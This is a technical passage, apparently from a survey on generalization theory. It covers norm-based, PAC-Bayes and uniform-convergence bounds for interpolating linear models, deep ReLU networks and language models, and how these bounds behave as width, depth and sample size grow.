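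3. The remaining norm can do little damage. If z changes a signal weight by s, the junk weights must cancel the effect on all n training inputs, which takes a squared norm of about s²n/λ. A vector z of length 1 can therefore change the squared error on new data by only about λ/n.
4. The worst test error is then about σ² + (λ/n)(B² − ‖ŵ‖²). If B is t times the minimum norm, this equals t²σ².

With the numbers above, allowing norms 10 percent over the minimum gives a gap of 1 + 0.01 × 21 = 1.21 instead of one of order 10. The guarantee also covers solutions whose norm is not exactly minimal, which matters because training methods outside linear regression rarely find the exact minimum.

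Fitting the training data does not ensure low test error without a small norm. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) examines linear classifiers that fit all the training data, called interpolators, for two kinds of random data with a fixed signal strength. When the number of examples is a small enough fraction of the number of dimensions, all but an exponentially small share of these classifiers have nearly the same test error. This typical error approaches 50% as the number of dimensions grows with the sample size fixed. Gradient descent and a simple linear program find much rarer classifiers that do better. The advantage of wide models in this setting therefore depends on which interpolator the training method selects.

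There is also a limit to what any selection can achieve. For linear regression with normal features, Zhou and colleagues show that the best conceivable interpolator, chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, has an average test error of

σ² · (h − 1)/(h − 1 − n).

For large samples, this lower bound is about 2σ² with twice as many features as examples and 1.1σ² with eleven times as many. So every interpolator of noisy data needs many more features than examples for its test error to come close to σ². The minimum-norm interpolator in the pure-noise example attains the lower bound exactly.

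### A formula for Gaussian data

Koehler and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. For every interpolator with norm at most B, where B is at least the norm of the true weight vector w\*, the test error is at most about

B² · (mean squared input norm)/n.

The exact theorem has an additional factor that approaches 1 as n grows. In the pure-noise example, the features play the role of the inputs, and their mean squared norm is 1. Putting the average squared norm of the fitted weights into the formula gives h/(h − n − 1). With 100 examples, the bound falls from 2.02 at 200 features to 1.112 at 1,000, close to the true errors of 2.01 and 1.111.

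The formula is the square of the Rademacher complexity bound for linear functions. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, explain why the square appears. The squared loss can change arbitrarily fast when the prediction is far from the label, so the usual step from outputs to losses fails. But its square root is the absolute error, which never changes faster than the prediction. The complexity therefore limits the difference between the square roots of the two errors:

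√(test error) ≤ √(training error) + complexity, approximately.

With zero training error, squaring both sides gives the formula of Koehler and colleagues.

The bound is useful with noisy labels only if its constant is 1. In the junk-feature problem, the formula gives about σ². With a constant of 2 it would give 2σ², which is too loose to show that the predictor is nearly optimal. An earlier bound of the same form, which holds for much more general data, has a constant of 200,000 and a factor of ln³ n.

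Koehler and colleagues also bound the smallest norm that fits the data. If the input variance is spread over many more than n directions, that norm is at most about

‖w\*‖ + σ√(n/(mean squared input norm)).

The second term is the price of fitting the noise, and it falls as the inputs get larger. Substituting this into the formula gives a test error of at most about

(σ + ‖w\*‖ · √((mean squared input norm)/n))².

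When the remaining term is small, fitting the noise exactly does almost no harm. If a few directions have large variance, a more refined version treats them separately.

### How far the results reach

*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) proves the square-root inequality for predictors with any training error, not just zero, and without assuming that the true relation is linear. For example, if the complexity is 1 and the training error is 0.01, the test error is at most about (0.1 + 1)² = 1.21.

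The 2023 work by Zhou, Dai and colleagues also covers several nonlinear problems, including ReLU regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single hidden unit; phase retrieval, where the labels give the size of a linear function but not its sign; and matrix sensing, where the unknown is a matrix. The results also apply to two-layer networks whose hidden units share their incoming weights. Unlike random-feature models, these networks are fully trained, but they are far more restricted than ordinary two-layer networks, where each unit has its own incoming weights.

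All these proofs need Gaussian inputs or features because they use a comparison theorem for Gaussian random matrices. The features of a ReLU network are not Gaussian. In many models, non-Gaussian features give the same training and test errors as Gaussian ones with the same covariance, but Zhou, Dai and colleagues show that this equivalence can fail. Yang and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption for one specific random-feature model, but rely on their two unproved assumptions. Koehler and colleagues describe extending uniform convergence over interpolators to deep networks as an open challenge.

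## What goes wrong beyond two layers

Neyshabur and colleagues' bound, which falls as width grows, covers only networks with one hidden layer. Its proof treats each hidden unit separately, which works because training does not change the data each unit receives. A second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, and training changes those outputs.

### Inputs that training changes

Take a three-layer network

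f(x) = V[W[Ux]₊]₊

in which W is an h × h matrix connecting two hidden layers of equal width. The units of the second hidden layer receive the features z = [Ux]₊. Let z⁰ be the features before training. Training then changes the values that enter the second layer's ReLUs by

Wz − W⁰z⁰ = (W − W⁰)z + W⁰(z − z⁰).

In a two-layer network, the fixed input x takes the place of z, so the second term is zero. The initial hidden weights then act as a fixed function, which the unit-by-unit proof can subtract. In the three-layer network, W⁰ is still fixed, but the features it multiplies can change. The class contains networks whose first layer has moved to fit the signs, and W⁰ passes that fit on to the output.

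Treating the second layer's units separately also gives a loose bound. Suppose the features of one input change by a vector of length D. With Kaiming initialization (variance 2/h for W⁰), each unit's initial weight vector has length about √2, so the change can alter that unit's value by up to √2 · D. If all h units reached this limit, their changes would form a vector of length √(2h) · D, or 256D at 32,768 units. They can't all reach it, because they receive the same change in features and no single change is the worst case for every unit. The true maximum is ‖W⁰‖₂ · D, which is about 2.8D at any large width. The unit-by-unit calculation therefore overstates the maximum change 4-fold at 64 units and 90-fold at 32,768.

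A proof can avoid this loss by treating each layer as a whole and bounding how much it stretches its input. Such bounds multiply together one norm per layer, and each norm can grow with width. The table gives values for networks with CIFAR-10 inputs and one output, where the weights in each layer have variance 2 divided by that layer's number of inputs. The last row uses the PAC-Bayes spectral bound and assumes that each hidden layer has moved a distance of 1 and the output layer has not moved.

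| Quantity | 64 units | 32,768 units |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms, two layers | 16 | 362 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, three layers | 181 | 92,700 |
| Product of spectral norms, three layers | 6.5 | 24 |
| PAC-Bayes spectral bound, three layers, before dividing by γ√n | 111 | 5,100 |

With a third layer, the product of Frobenius norms grows as h instead of √h, and with L weight matrices it grows as h^((L−1)/2). The spectral norms grow much less, but the bounds that use them still have the √h factor from their two-layer forms. A modest decrease in how far one layer moves cannot offset this growth.

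### Capping the Frobenius norms

Width disappears from the formula if every layer has a fixed cap on its Frobenius norm. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, prove that the complexity of a ReLU network with one output is then at most

(1 + √(2L ln 2)) · (product of the Frobenius caps) · (root mean square input norm)/√n.

The proof removes one layer at a time. As in the path-norm proof, the layer that maximizes the match with the random signs puts its whole norm on a single unit, so the number of units does not matter. Removing each layer's ReLU introduces a factor of 2, so earlier proofs ended with a factor of 2^L for L layers. Golowich and colleagues apply an exponential function to the match before removing any layers and take a logarithm at the end. This puts the 2^L inside the logarithm, and the final factor grows roughly as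 √L. For ten layers, it is 4.7 instead of 1,024.

They also remove the explicit dependence on depth. If the product of the Frobenius norms is bounded and the product of the spectral norms is not too small, a deep network must contain a layer whose weight matrix is close to rank one. Replacing it with a rank-one matrix hardly changes the output. The layers above it then compute a function of a single number, which adds little complexity. However, the resulting bound shrinks with the sample size n as 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

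Practical networks do not satisfy these conditions. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded product quite restrictive, because a Frobenius norm of 2 in each layer makes the product 2^L. With the initial norms from the table and 50,000 inputs of norm 1, twice the complexity of the three-layer class is 4.9 at 64 units and about 2,500 at 32,768 units. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) consider a case where every matrix has spectral norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches perpendicular directions). The number of training examples needed is then proportional to r^L, which is 100,000 for r = 10 and five layers.

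Capping the weight matrices in a norm weaker than the Frobenius norm can make the complexity depend on width again. The Schatten p-norm of a matrix is the p-norm of its singular values, so p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm and p = ∞ the spectral norm. For p above 2, Golowich and colleagues prove a lower bound on the complexity that contains the factor h^(1/2 − 1/p), where h is the width. At 32,768 units, this factor is 13 for p = 4 and 181 for the spectral norm. For deeper networks, their construction needs an activation that combines several units, so it does not show whether the same bound holds for deeper ReLU networks.

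Magen and Shamir need to limit the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, and the spectral norm for the others. Their guarantee for deep networks is independent of width, but it builds on a result in which the number of examples is exponential in B²/ε². For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ examples, before constants and logarithms. The guarantee also measures the weights from zero, so the random initial weights count in full. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a text from November 2026, still has the same basic tradeoff for ReLU regression. It obtains a statistical bound that doesn't depend on width by controlling a product of norms, but the bound keeps a factor that depends on depth.

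### Bounds for a compressed or randomized network

Another approach is to prove the guarantee for a simpler network that behaves like the trained one. If a network can be described in k bits, there are at most 2^k such networks, and the standard bound for finite classes limits the gap to about √(k ln 2/(2n)). With 50,000 examples, a bound of 0.5 limits the description to about 36,000 bits. A three-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 1,024 units per hidden layer has 4.2 million weights, so the limit is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight.

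Compression on this scale requires a network that tolerates errors in its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, describe the condition that Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and colleagues used in 2018. Let g be the output of one layer and J the matrix that carries small changes in g to a later layer. The "interlayer cushion" is

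‖Jg‖/(‖J‖_F · ‖g‖).

Random noise has no preferred direction, so J multiplies its length by about ‖J‖_F/√h. The ratio of noise to signal is therefore multiplied by 1/(cushion × √h). With 1,024 units and a cushion of 0.25, the ratio falls to an eighth of its original value as the noise passes to the higher layer. This makes it possible to replace the weights with a cruder description.

However, the resulting guarantee holds for the compressed network, and the original could in principle make more errors on new data. The bound also still depends on width. Nagarajan and Kolter compare a dozen bounds in their paper on uniform convergence and list the compression bound as small but polynomial in width.

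The two-layer PAC-Bayes proof gets its factor of √h from making the noise in the weights small enough to leave every answer unchanged. A bound on the error of the noisy, or randomized, network doesn't need this step, because it can use the average training error under the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter's comparison includes a 2017 bound by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy that is below 1 on MNIST and has no explicit dependence on the number of parameters. It also includes a 2019 bound by Wenda Zhou and colleagues that is below 1 on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs. Both groups optimized the network to make the bound small, and the ImageNet network was compressed as well as randomized.

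Converting a bound for a network with noise into one for the original network usually adds a factor of width. Ledent and colleagues describe a PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks that contains Frobenius norms, has no additional factor of width, and is below 1 in various cases. It covers only two smooth activations, and its versions for the network without noise do have a factor of width.

### A guarantee for the original deep network

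Nagarajan and Kolter's noise-resilience bound covers the original network and avoids the product of spectral norms. They first check on the training data that each layer's outputs are not too large, that small changes do not grow much between layers, and that no value entering a ReLU is too close to zero. They then prove, layer by layer, that these conditions also hold on most new data. If the lower layers satisfy the conditions on a new input, noise barely disturbs the next layer, so that layer's conditions also carry over from the training data.

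Up to logarithms, the bound on the gap is

L · √h · M · (distance from initialization)/√n,

where M is the largest of five measured quantities. For networks with 40 units per layer, trained on 4,096 MNIST digits, four of the quantities grew with depth roughly like 1.57^L, while the product of spectral norms grew like 2.15^L. The full bound was far larger than the older ones at small depths, but it was lower at a depth of 28.

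The largest quantity in M is usually inversely proportional to the smallest absolute value entering any ReLU on any training example. In a network with ten hidden layers of 1,280 units, 4,096 examples produce about 52 million such inputs. If they behaved like independent standard normal variables, the one closest to zero would have an absolute value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Nagarajan and Kolter found that in wide networks the smallest value was rounded to zero, which left the bound undefined.

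Even without this problem, the bound would have the wrong trend. At depths of 8 and 14, the quantity for the output fell like 1/√h as the width h grew, which would cancel the explicit √h. But the quantity that tracks changes between individual units did not depend on width. Since M is the maximum, the bound grows at least like √h at a fixed distance from initialization. It could stay flat only if that distance shrank like 1/√h.

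### Deep networks measured from initialization since 2025

The bound of Ledent and colleagues allows any reference matrices chosen in advance, including the initial weights. It uses the tendency of deep networks to learn matrices of low rank. The proof splits each matrix at a threshold: the large singular values form a matrix of low rank, which takes few numbers to describe, and the remainder has a small norm. For matrices of rank r, the number of examples needed is about

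h · r · L²,

compared with h²L² for counting weights. With h = 1,000, r = 10 and L = 5, these are 250,000 and 25 million, before constants and logarithms. The first number still grows in proportion to h if the rank stays the same. The bound usually works better when the reference is zero, because it then benefits directly from the low rank of the trained matrices.

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) contains a bound for all networks within a distance R of a fixed initialization. It assumes that their outputs tolerate weight perturbations up to a size τ. The gap is then at most

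4 · √((R²h ln(4Lh)/τ² + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)),

where h is the largest dimension of any weight matrix, including the input dimension. With three layers, R = τ, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.38 for h = 64 and 11.6 for h = 32,768. The proof uses Gaussian noise centred on the initial weights, and the factor of h comes from the spectral norm of that noise, much as in the older PAC-Bayes bound.

A different kind of result does improve with width. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, compare a deep network with the kernel method that it approaches at infinite width. After T steps of gradient descent with step size η, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most of order

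C^L · d(ηT)⁴/h,

where C is a constant that depends on the activation. Doubling the width halves this limit. Earlier proofs for two-layer networks relied on the independence of the random features, but in a deep network the features depend on one another across layers. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the network directly with the infinite-width kernel.

The improvement stops at the error of the kernel method, which does not depend on h. The required width is also enormous. In one standard case, where the error above the best possible falls like 1/√n, the width must be at least of order C^L · d · n^(5/2). With 10,000 examples, n^(5/2) alone is 10 billion. The theorem requires a smooth, bounded activation. Its proof follows the training algorithm step by step, so it isn't a uniform-convergence bound for a class of networks.

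*Architecture independent generalization bounds for overparametrized deep ReLU networks* (2025) gives a bound that does not depend on the number or width of the layers, by constructing the weights from the training data instead of finding them by gradient descent. The constructed networks have zero training loss. In tests on MNIST with shallow networks, the bound was worse for networks trained from random weights.

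None of these results gives ordinary deep ReLU networks a bound that stays constant as width grows when distances from initialization are held fixed. Lei and Xie's path-norm bound covers only two-layer networks, and no deep version appears to have been published.

### Networks for physical equations

Researchers who solve differential equations with neural networks have proved bounds that don't explicitly depend on width, but these also depend on norm caps. One design, the deep operator network, learns to solve a family of equations. Its "branch" network takes a function, such as the force on a pendulum over time, sampled at fixed points. Its "trunk" network takes the time or place at which the user wants the solution. The prediction is the inner product of the two networks' outputs.

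Gopalani, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Size-Independent Generalization Bounds for Deep Operator Nets*, bound the complexity of such networks when both parts have L layers. Their main theorem uses the absolute value as the activation. The bound is proportional to 2^(L−1)/√n times a product of caps:

- For the top two layers, the cap applies to a path norm over pairs, each consisting of one branch unit and one trunk unit. It adds up the absolute output weight of each pair times the norms of the two units' incoming weights.
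- For each lower layer, the cap applies to the largest value of Σⱼₖ |aⱼbₖ| · ‖Bⱼ‖ · ‖Tₖ‖ over vectors a and b of length 1, where Bⱼ and Tₖ are rows of the branch and trunk matrices.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second expression equals ‖B‖_F · ‖T‖_F. Under Kaiming initialization this is about 2h, which is 128 for 64 units and 65,536 for 32,768 units. The path norm over pairs is also initially proportional to h, because it is a sum of h² terms of order 1/h. With three layers in each part, the product of caps therefore grows like h² before training, even though h does not appear in the formula.

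Gopalani and colleagues measured part of their bound and compared it with the generalization gap as the training set grew. They report a correlation, but a comparison across sample sizes cannot show whether the norms stay bounded as width grows.

They also remove the factor 2^(L−1) by using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors smaller than 2^(−(L−1)) and linear for larger ones. Part of this gain comes from making the loss itself smaller. For large errors, the slope of the loss is also 2^(−(L−1)), so the loss shrinks by the same factor as the bound.

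Andre-Sloan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations*, avoid the problem of depth by using two-layer networks. The equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. Instead of learning from known solutions, the network learns by reducing the amount by which its output violates the equations and the starting conditions. With Nᵣ training points inside the flow and N₀ for the starting conditions, the average worst-case gap over the class is at most

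Cᵣ/√Nᵣ + C₀/√N₀.

The constants depend on upper bounds on several norms of the weights, and Cᵣ is proportional to the fluid's viscosity. Width does not appear explicitly. The equations contain second derivatives, and differentiating a unit's output twice multiplies it by two of its incoming weights, so these weights matter more than in ordinary regression. The theorem covers smooth activations such as powers of tanh, but not the ReLU.

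Andre-Sloan and colleagues tested the bound on the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard flow problem. The theorem assumes the norm caps and does not show that wider trained networks stay within them.

### Larger language models trained on more data

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for language models that tightens as the models grow. The bound applies to models trained on the amount of data that makes the best use of a given computing budget, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore trains on ten times as many tokens.

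Earlier bounds treated each document as one example. Modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so those bounds required compressing the model more than 100-fold, which made it perform much worse. Finzi and colleagues instead bound the average error on the next token given the preceding text. Each token then counts as an example, which gives far more examples, although the tokens are not independent.

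The bound applies to a slightly altered model. It stores each weight with b bits (quantization) and mixes its predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing, so that no single token can cause an unlimited loss. For N parameters and D tokens, the complexity is

C = (N/D) · b ln 2,

apart from a negligible term. The expected loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

C ln(vocabulary size) + Σ√C + √(2C) + (quantization gap).

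Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss from storing the weights with fewer bits. In a typical example from the paper, with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, the excess is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The guarantee is meaningful because uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest model because it failed to quantize properly. Σ fell roughly as 0.27 + 8,337/N^0.54, which is 0.75 at 70 million parameters and 0.39 at one billion. The quantization gap also fell. But the first and third terms, which make up most of the bound, stayed the same because N/D and b were fixed.

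Widening a network on fixed data loosens this bound. For a model with one billion parameters, 20 billion training tokens and 4 bits per weight, C is 0.14 and the first term is 1.5 nats. Making the layers about 3.2 times as wide gives roughly ten billion parameters. With the same number of tokens, C rises to 1.4 and the first term to 15 nats, so the bound is vacuous. At fixed data and precision, the bound behaves like one based on parameter count.

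A second version of the bound replaces the stored size of the model with an estimate of the information it contains. The estimate assumes that a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a model while the sender transmits the training data. Each token takes as many bits to send as the current model's loss on it. The total number of bits, minus the number needed to send the same data with the final model, is an upper bound on the information in the model. For Pythia, this upper bound grew roughly like √N, so the information per token falls as models and data grow together. The resulting generalization bound is weaker than the quantized version at the sizes tested, but its complexity term should become smaller than the quantized version's at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

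This version also behaves differently when the data are fixed. Finzi and colleagues approximate the loss of a model with N parameters after k tokens by

E + A/N^α + B/k^β.

Subtracting the final loss from the loss at each earlier step cancels the term with N. The information limit is then about Bβ/(1 − β) · D^(1−β), which depends on the amount of data but not on model size. If the approximation holds, widening the network on fixed data does not change the complexity term. Finzi and colleagues did not test this case, because they increased model size and dataset size together.

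## Whether a bound with the right width trend explains generalization

A bound that falls as units are added ranks networks of different widths in the right order. If it also explains why those networks do well on new data, it should respond correctly when something other than width changes. For example, it should fall as the sample size n grows, because more data reliably lowers test error. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found that many bounds fail this test. They then constructed learning problems in which every two-sided uniform-convergence bound must fail.

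They want a bound to meet five requirements. It should be small enough to be informative, apply to the trained network without modification, and grow as more of the true labels are replaced with random ones. It should also change with width and depth as the test error does, and fall as quickly as the test error with the number of training examples, n. No bound they knew of met all five.

### More data can make a bound worse

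Their main experiments used fully connected networks of depth five with 1,024 units per layer. They trained the networks on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, until 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With the margin fixed this way, only the norms and n vary in the bounds.

As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The spectral bounds of 2017 and 2018 contain a factor of 1/√n, but the norms grew faster than this factor shrank, so both bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. A bound based on parameter count would instead fall as 1/√n.

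Nagarajan and Kolter checked several harmless explanations:

- The initial weights might be a poor point to measure from. But two networks trained on different samples from the same initial weights also ended further apart as n grew, so no other fixed reference point would remove the growth.
- Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the weights outwards. But with the squared loss, which has a minimum at a finite distance, the distance from initialization still grew at about n^0.35.
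- A larger margin threshold γ would make the bounds smaller. But with γ at the median training margin, which already concedes a training term of one half, the bounds still grew as n^0.48.
- The network's output might have tall bumps around the training points that leave its decisions unchanged. Training margins would then exceed test margins, and a margin bound would have to cover the difference. But the average difference was well below 10 for large samples and shrank as n^(−0.33).

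Batch size made a large difference, as did depth.

| Setting | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, batch size 1 | Rise as n^0.68 | Falls as n^(−0.43) |
| Batch size 32 | Fall as n^(−0.23) | Falls as n^(−0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | Fall as n^(−0.066) | Falls as n^(−0.35) |

The last row omits the √(h/n) term from the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues that falls with width. With sixteen times as much data, the rest of the bound falls by 17 percent and the test error by 62 percent. The rest is a product of norms divided by √n, so the product must have grown at about n^0.43. The omitted term falls at a reasonable rate, but at this width it is large enough on its own to make the bound vacuous.

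The distance from initialization therefore helps explain the effect of width but not the effect of more data. The exact random-feature formulas showed the same pattern for noisy labels, whereas the MNIST labels here had no added noise. Neyshabur and colleagues used batches of 64 for their width experiments, so the steepest rise in the table probably does not apply to their networks. However, at n = 16,384, larger batches lowered the deep bounds by about two orders of magnitude even though the test error rose slightly.

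### The smallest class a bound can cover

A bound can be loose because its class of functions includes many that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter rule out this explanation by shrinking the class as far as possible.

Choose a collection of training sets that has total probability at least 1 − δ. Let the class contain only the functions that the algorithm learns from the training sets in this collection. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is then the largest value of

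|test error of f − error of f on S|

over all functions f in the class and all training sets S in the collection, for the best choice of collection. A smaller class would leave out functions that the algorithm really does learn.

Even so, f and S vary separately, so the maximum includes functions learned from one training set and evaluated on another. These pairs can make the bound fail.

### A linear classifier that memorizes noise

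The simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1), u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and n is the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are independent normal numbers with variance 32/D. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example to increase y times the output. This gives signal weights 2nu and noise weights Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the noise of example i.

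With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the margin has these parts:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right, because new noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise it memorized. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set makes the classifier get every example in it wrong.

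Nobody would meet that reversed training set by chance after training on the original. The bound has to allow for it anyway:

1. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set has the same distribution as the original.
2. Let δ be 1/4. A random training set falls outside the chosen collection with probability at most 1/4, and so does its reversed version. Both are therefore inside with probability at least 1/2.
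3. Nearly all training sets lead to a classifier with test error of at most some small ε that misclassifies the whole reversed set. So the collection contains a pair with this property, and the gap for that pair is at least 1 − ε.

The theorem holds for every δ up to 1/4 and for the ramp loss with any γ up to 1, provided D is at least of order n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε).

The ordinary bound for linear functions fails here because the norm of the weight vector grows as √n even without label noise, much as the norms grew on MNIST. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36, so twice the complexity divided by the margin is about 1.9 at every sample size.

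If we treat the coordinates as fixed features, D plays the role of width. Adding noise coordinates at a fixed n lowers the test error, because the noise in a new data point then interferes less. But ε also shrinks, so the lower limit on the bound, 1 − ε, moves closer to 1. In this example, extra features improve generalization while even the tightest uniform-convergence bound stays nearly vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter do not present the example as a model of wide networks, but they prove a similar failure for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights.

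Setting the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with few weights, a low test error and a small bound. The theorem shows that uniform convergence cannot extend this guarantee to the trained classifier.

### The two-sphere experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to classify 1,000-dimensional inputs by which of two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.1, they lie on. They used batches of 64 and n training examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

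They then moved every training point straight to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even with about 60,000 of them. Since the points are uniform on each sphere, the moved set has the same distribution as a real training set, and the rest of the argument is the same as in the linear case.

Earlier work had shown that small changes to test points on such spheres can cause mistakes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's thesis, notes that this is not enough for the argument. The argument needs a whole set of misclassified points that corresponds to the training set, and the changes cannot be arbitrary.

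Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that trained deep networks generally have a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training points, and that these irregularities rarely affect new data.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the sphere result to a more specific cause. They studied infinitely wide ReLU networks whose only constant offset is in the output. Along any direction, the trained output at radius r has the form

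c + r · g,

where c is the same for all directions and g depends on the direction. Suppose the targets are 1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, and training fits them exactly.

- For a training point on the inner sphere, c + g = 1. The output at the matching outer point is 1.1 − 0.1c, which is negative, as it should be, only if c is above 11.
- For a training point on the outer sphere, c + 1.1g = −1. The output at the matching inner point is (0.1c − 1)/1.1, which is positive only if c is above 10.

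When c is below 10, the network therefore misclassifies every moved training point. It can still do well on new points, because in most other directions the output changes sign between the spheres. According to the paper's averaged calculation, c rises towards 21 as n grows, so the effect disappears with enough data. A larger initial offset also raises c. In experiments with kernels, the jumps in accuracy occurred where predicted. In a trained network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a larger offset removed the effect.

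Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from data in which only the radius matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. This makes the spheres weaker evidence about image classifiers, but it does not affect the linear theorem or the MNIST measurements. They also tried to separate a clean part of the network from a noisy one. The most important component of the kernel solution classified all training and test points correctly, but it still failed on the moved points when the sample was small.

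### One-sided bounds and margins

In both examples, the classifier has a low test error and a high error on the bad dataset. A guarantee against overfitting only needs to rule out the opposite case, a low training error and a high test error, so the theorem might not apply to a purely one-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound the gap between training and test error in both directions. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

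Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, addressed both points in a similar linear problem. Each input is a signal, +μ or −μ depending on the label, plus noise in d − 1 other directions. The vector μ has length 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ per coordinate. Consider two weight vectors of length 1:

- The vector μ ignores the noise and has a margin of 1 on every example.
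- A vector built from the training noise ignores the signal and has a training margin of about σ√(d/n).

If σ√(d/n) is above 1, memorizing the noise gives a larger margin than using the signal. The classifier with the largest margin mixes the signal and noise vectors in proportion to their margins. With n = 1,000, d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 0.004, the signal vector has margin 1 and the noise vector has margin 2. On the training data, the signal contributes 0.45 to the mixture's margin and the noise contributes 1.79, for a total of 2.24. On a new example, the signal still contributes 0.45 but the noise contributes only about ±0.06, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

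If we reverse the signal in every training example, keep the noise and labels, and train again, the new classifier learns the signal backwards but memorizes the same noise. On the original training data it has a margin of 1.79 − 0.45 = 1.34, so its training error is zero. On new examples from the original distribution it is almost always wrong. One-sided bounds therefore fail as well, because the test error is far higher than the training error.

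The argument needs a stronger assumption than Nagarajan and Kolter's. The bad classifier comes from a data distribution in which μ points the opposite way, so the class contains it only if the same bound must hold for both distributions. Glasgow and colleagues consider this reasonable because someone proving a bound usually does not know the correct rule in advance.

The example also shows that margin bounds can be far above the true error. The bad classifier has 60 percent of the largest possible margin and an error close to 1, so a valid bound proportional to 1/margin must be close to 1 for it. The same bound must then be at least about 0.6 for the classifier with the largest margin, whose true error is almost zero. Glasgow and colleagues prove a similar limit for any fixed power of the margin. The guarantee of Wei and colleagues improves with width because the largest possible margin grows,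 but for data like these, with many more dimensions than examples, a larger margin cannot bring such a bound down to the true error.

Weak weight decay would not help, because it leads to the solution with the largest margin, which here is the one that memorizes. This argument does not cover stronger regularization, though Glasgow and colleagues point out that the memorizing part fits the data with a smaller norm than the signal does.

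Their positive result, proved without uniform convergence, is that in the same problem every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum attainable on the training set has a small test error. A classifier with half that maximum margin may fail completely.

They prove matching results for two-layer networks on data with four signal directions, much like the problem that Wei and colleagues used to separate networks from kernels. But these results require the activation to be [t]₊ raised to a power strictly between 1 and 2. For the ordinary ReLU, the range in which uniform convergence fails but near-maximal margins still generalize disappears. The theorem also covers networks with near-maximal margins, which gradient descent may not reach.

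### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the trained predictor and apply it to a substitute. The average generalization gap of a predictor f is the sum of three parts:

1. the test error of f minus the test error of the substitute
2. the generalization gap of the substitute
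3. the substitute's training error minus that of f.

This equation holds for any substitute. The aim is to find one that belongs to a class with a small uniform bound and has errors that are easy to compare with those of f.

For linear regression with noisy labels, f is the minimum-norm interpolator. Negrea and colleagues show that no class containing f with probability above 2/3 has a two-sided uniform bound that stays at or below 1.5σ² as the problem grows, where σ² is the noise variance. Yet, as in the junk-feature problem, the test error of f can approach σ². They replace f with the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. This substitute has a training error of about σ² on the noisy labels, the gap between its training and test error vanishes, and its test error differs little from that of f. Adding these three quantities gives a test error close to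 σ² for f.

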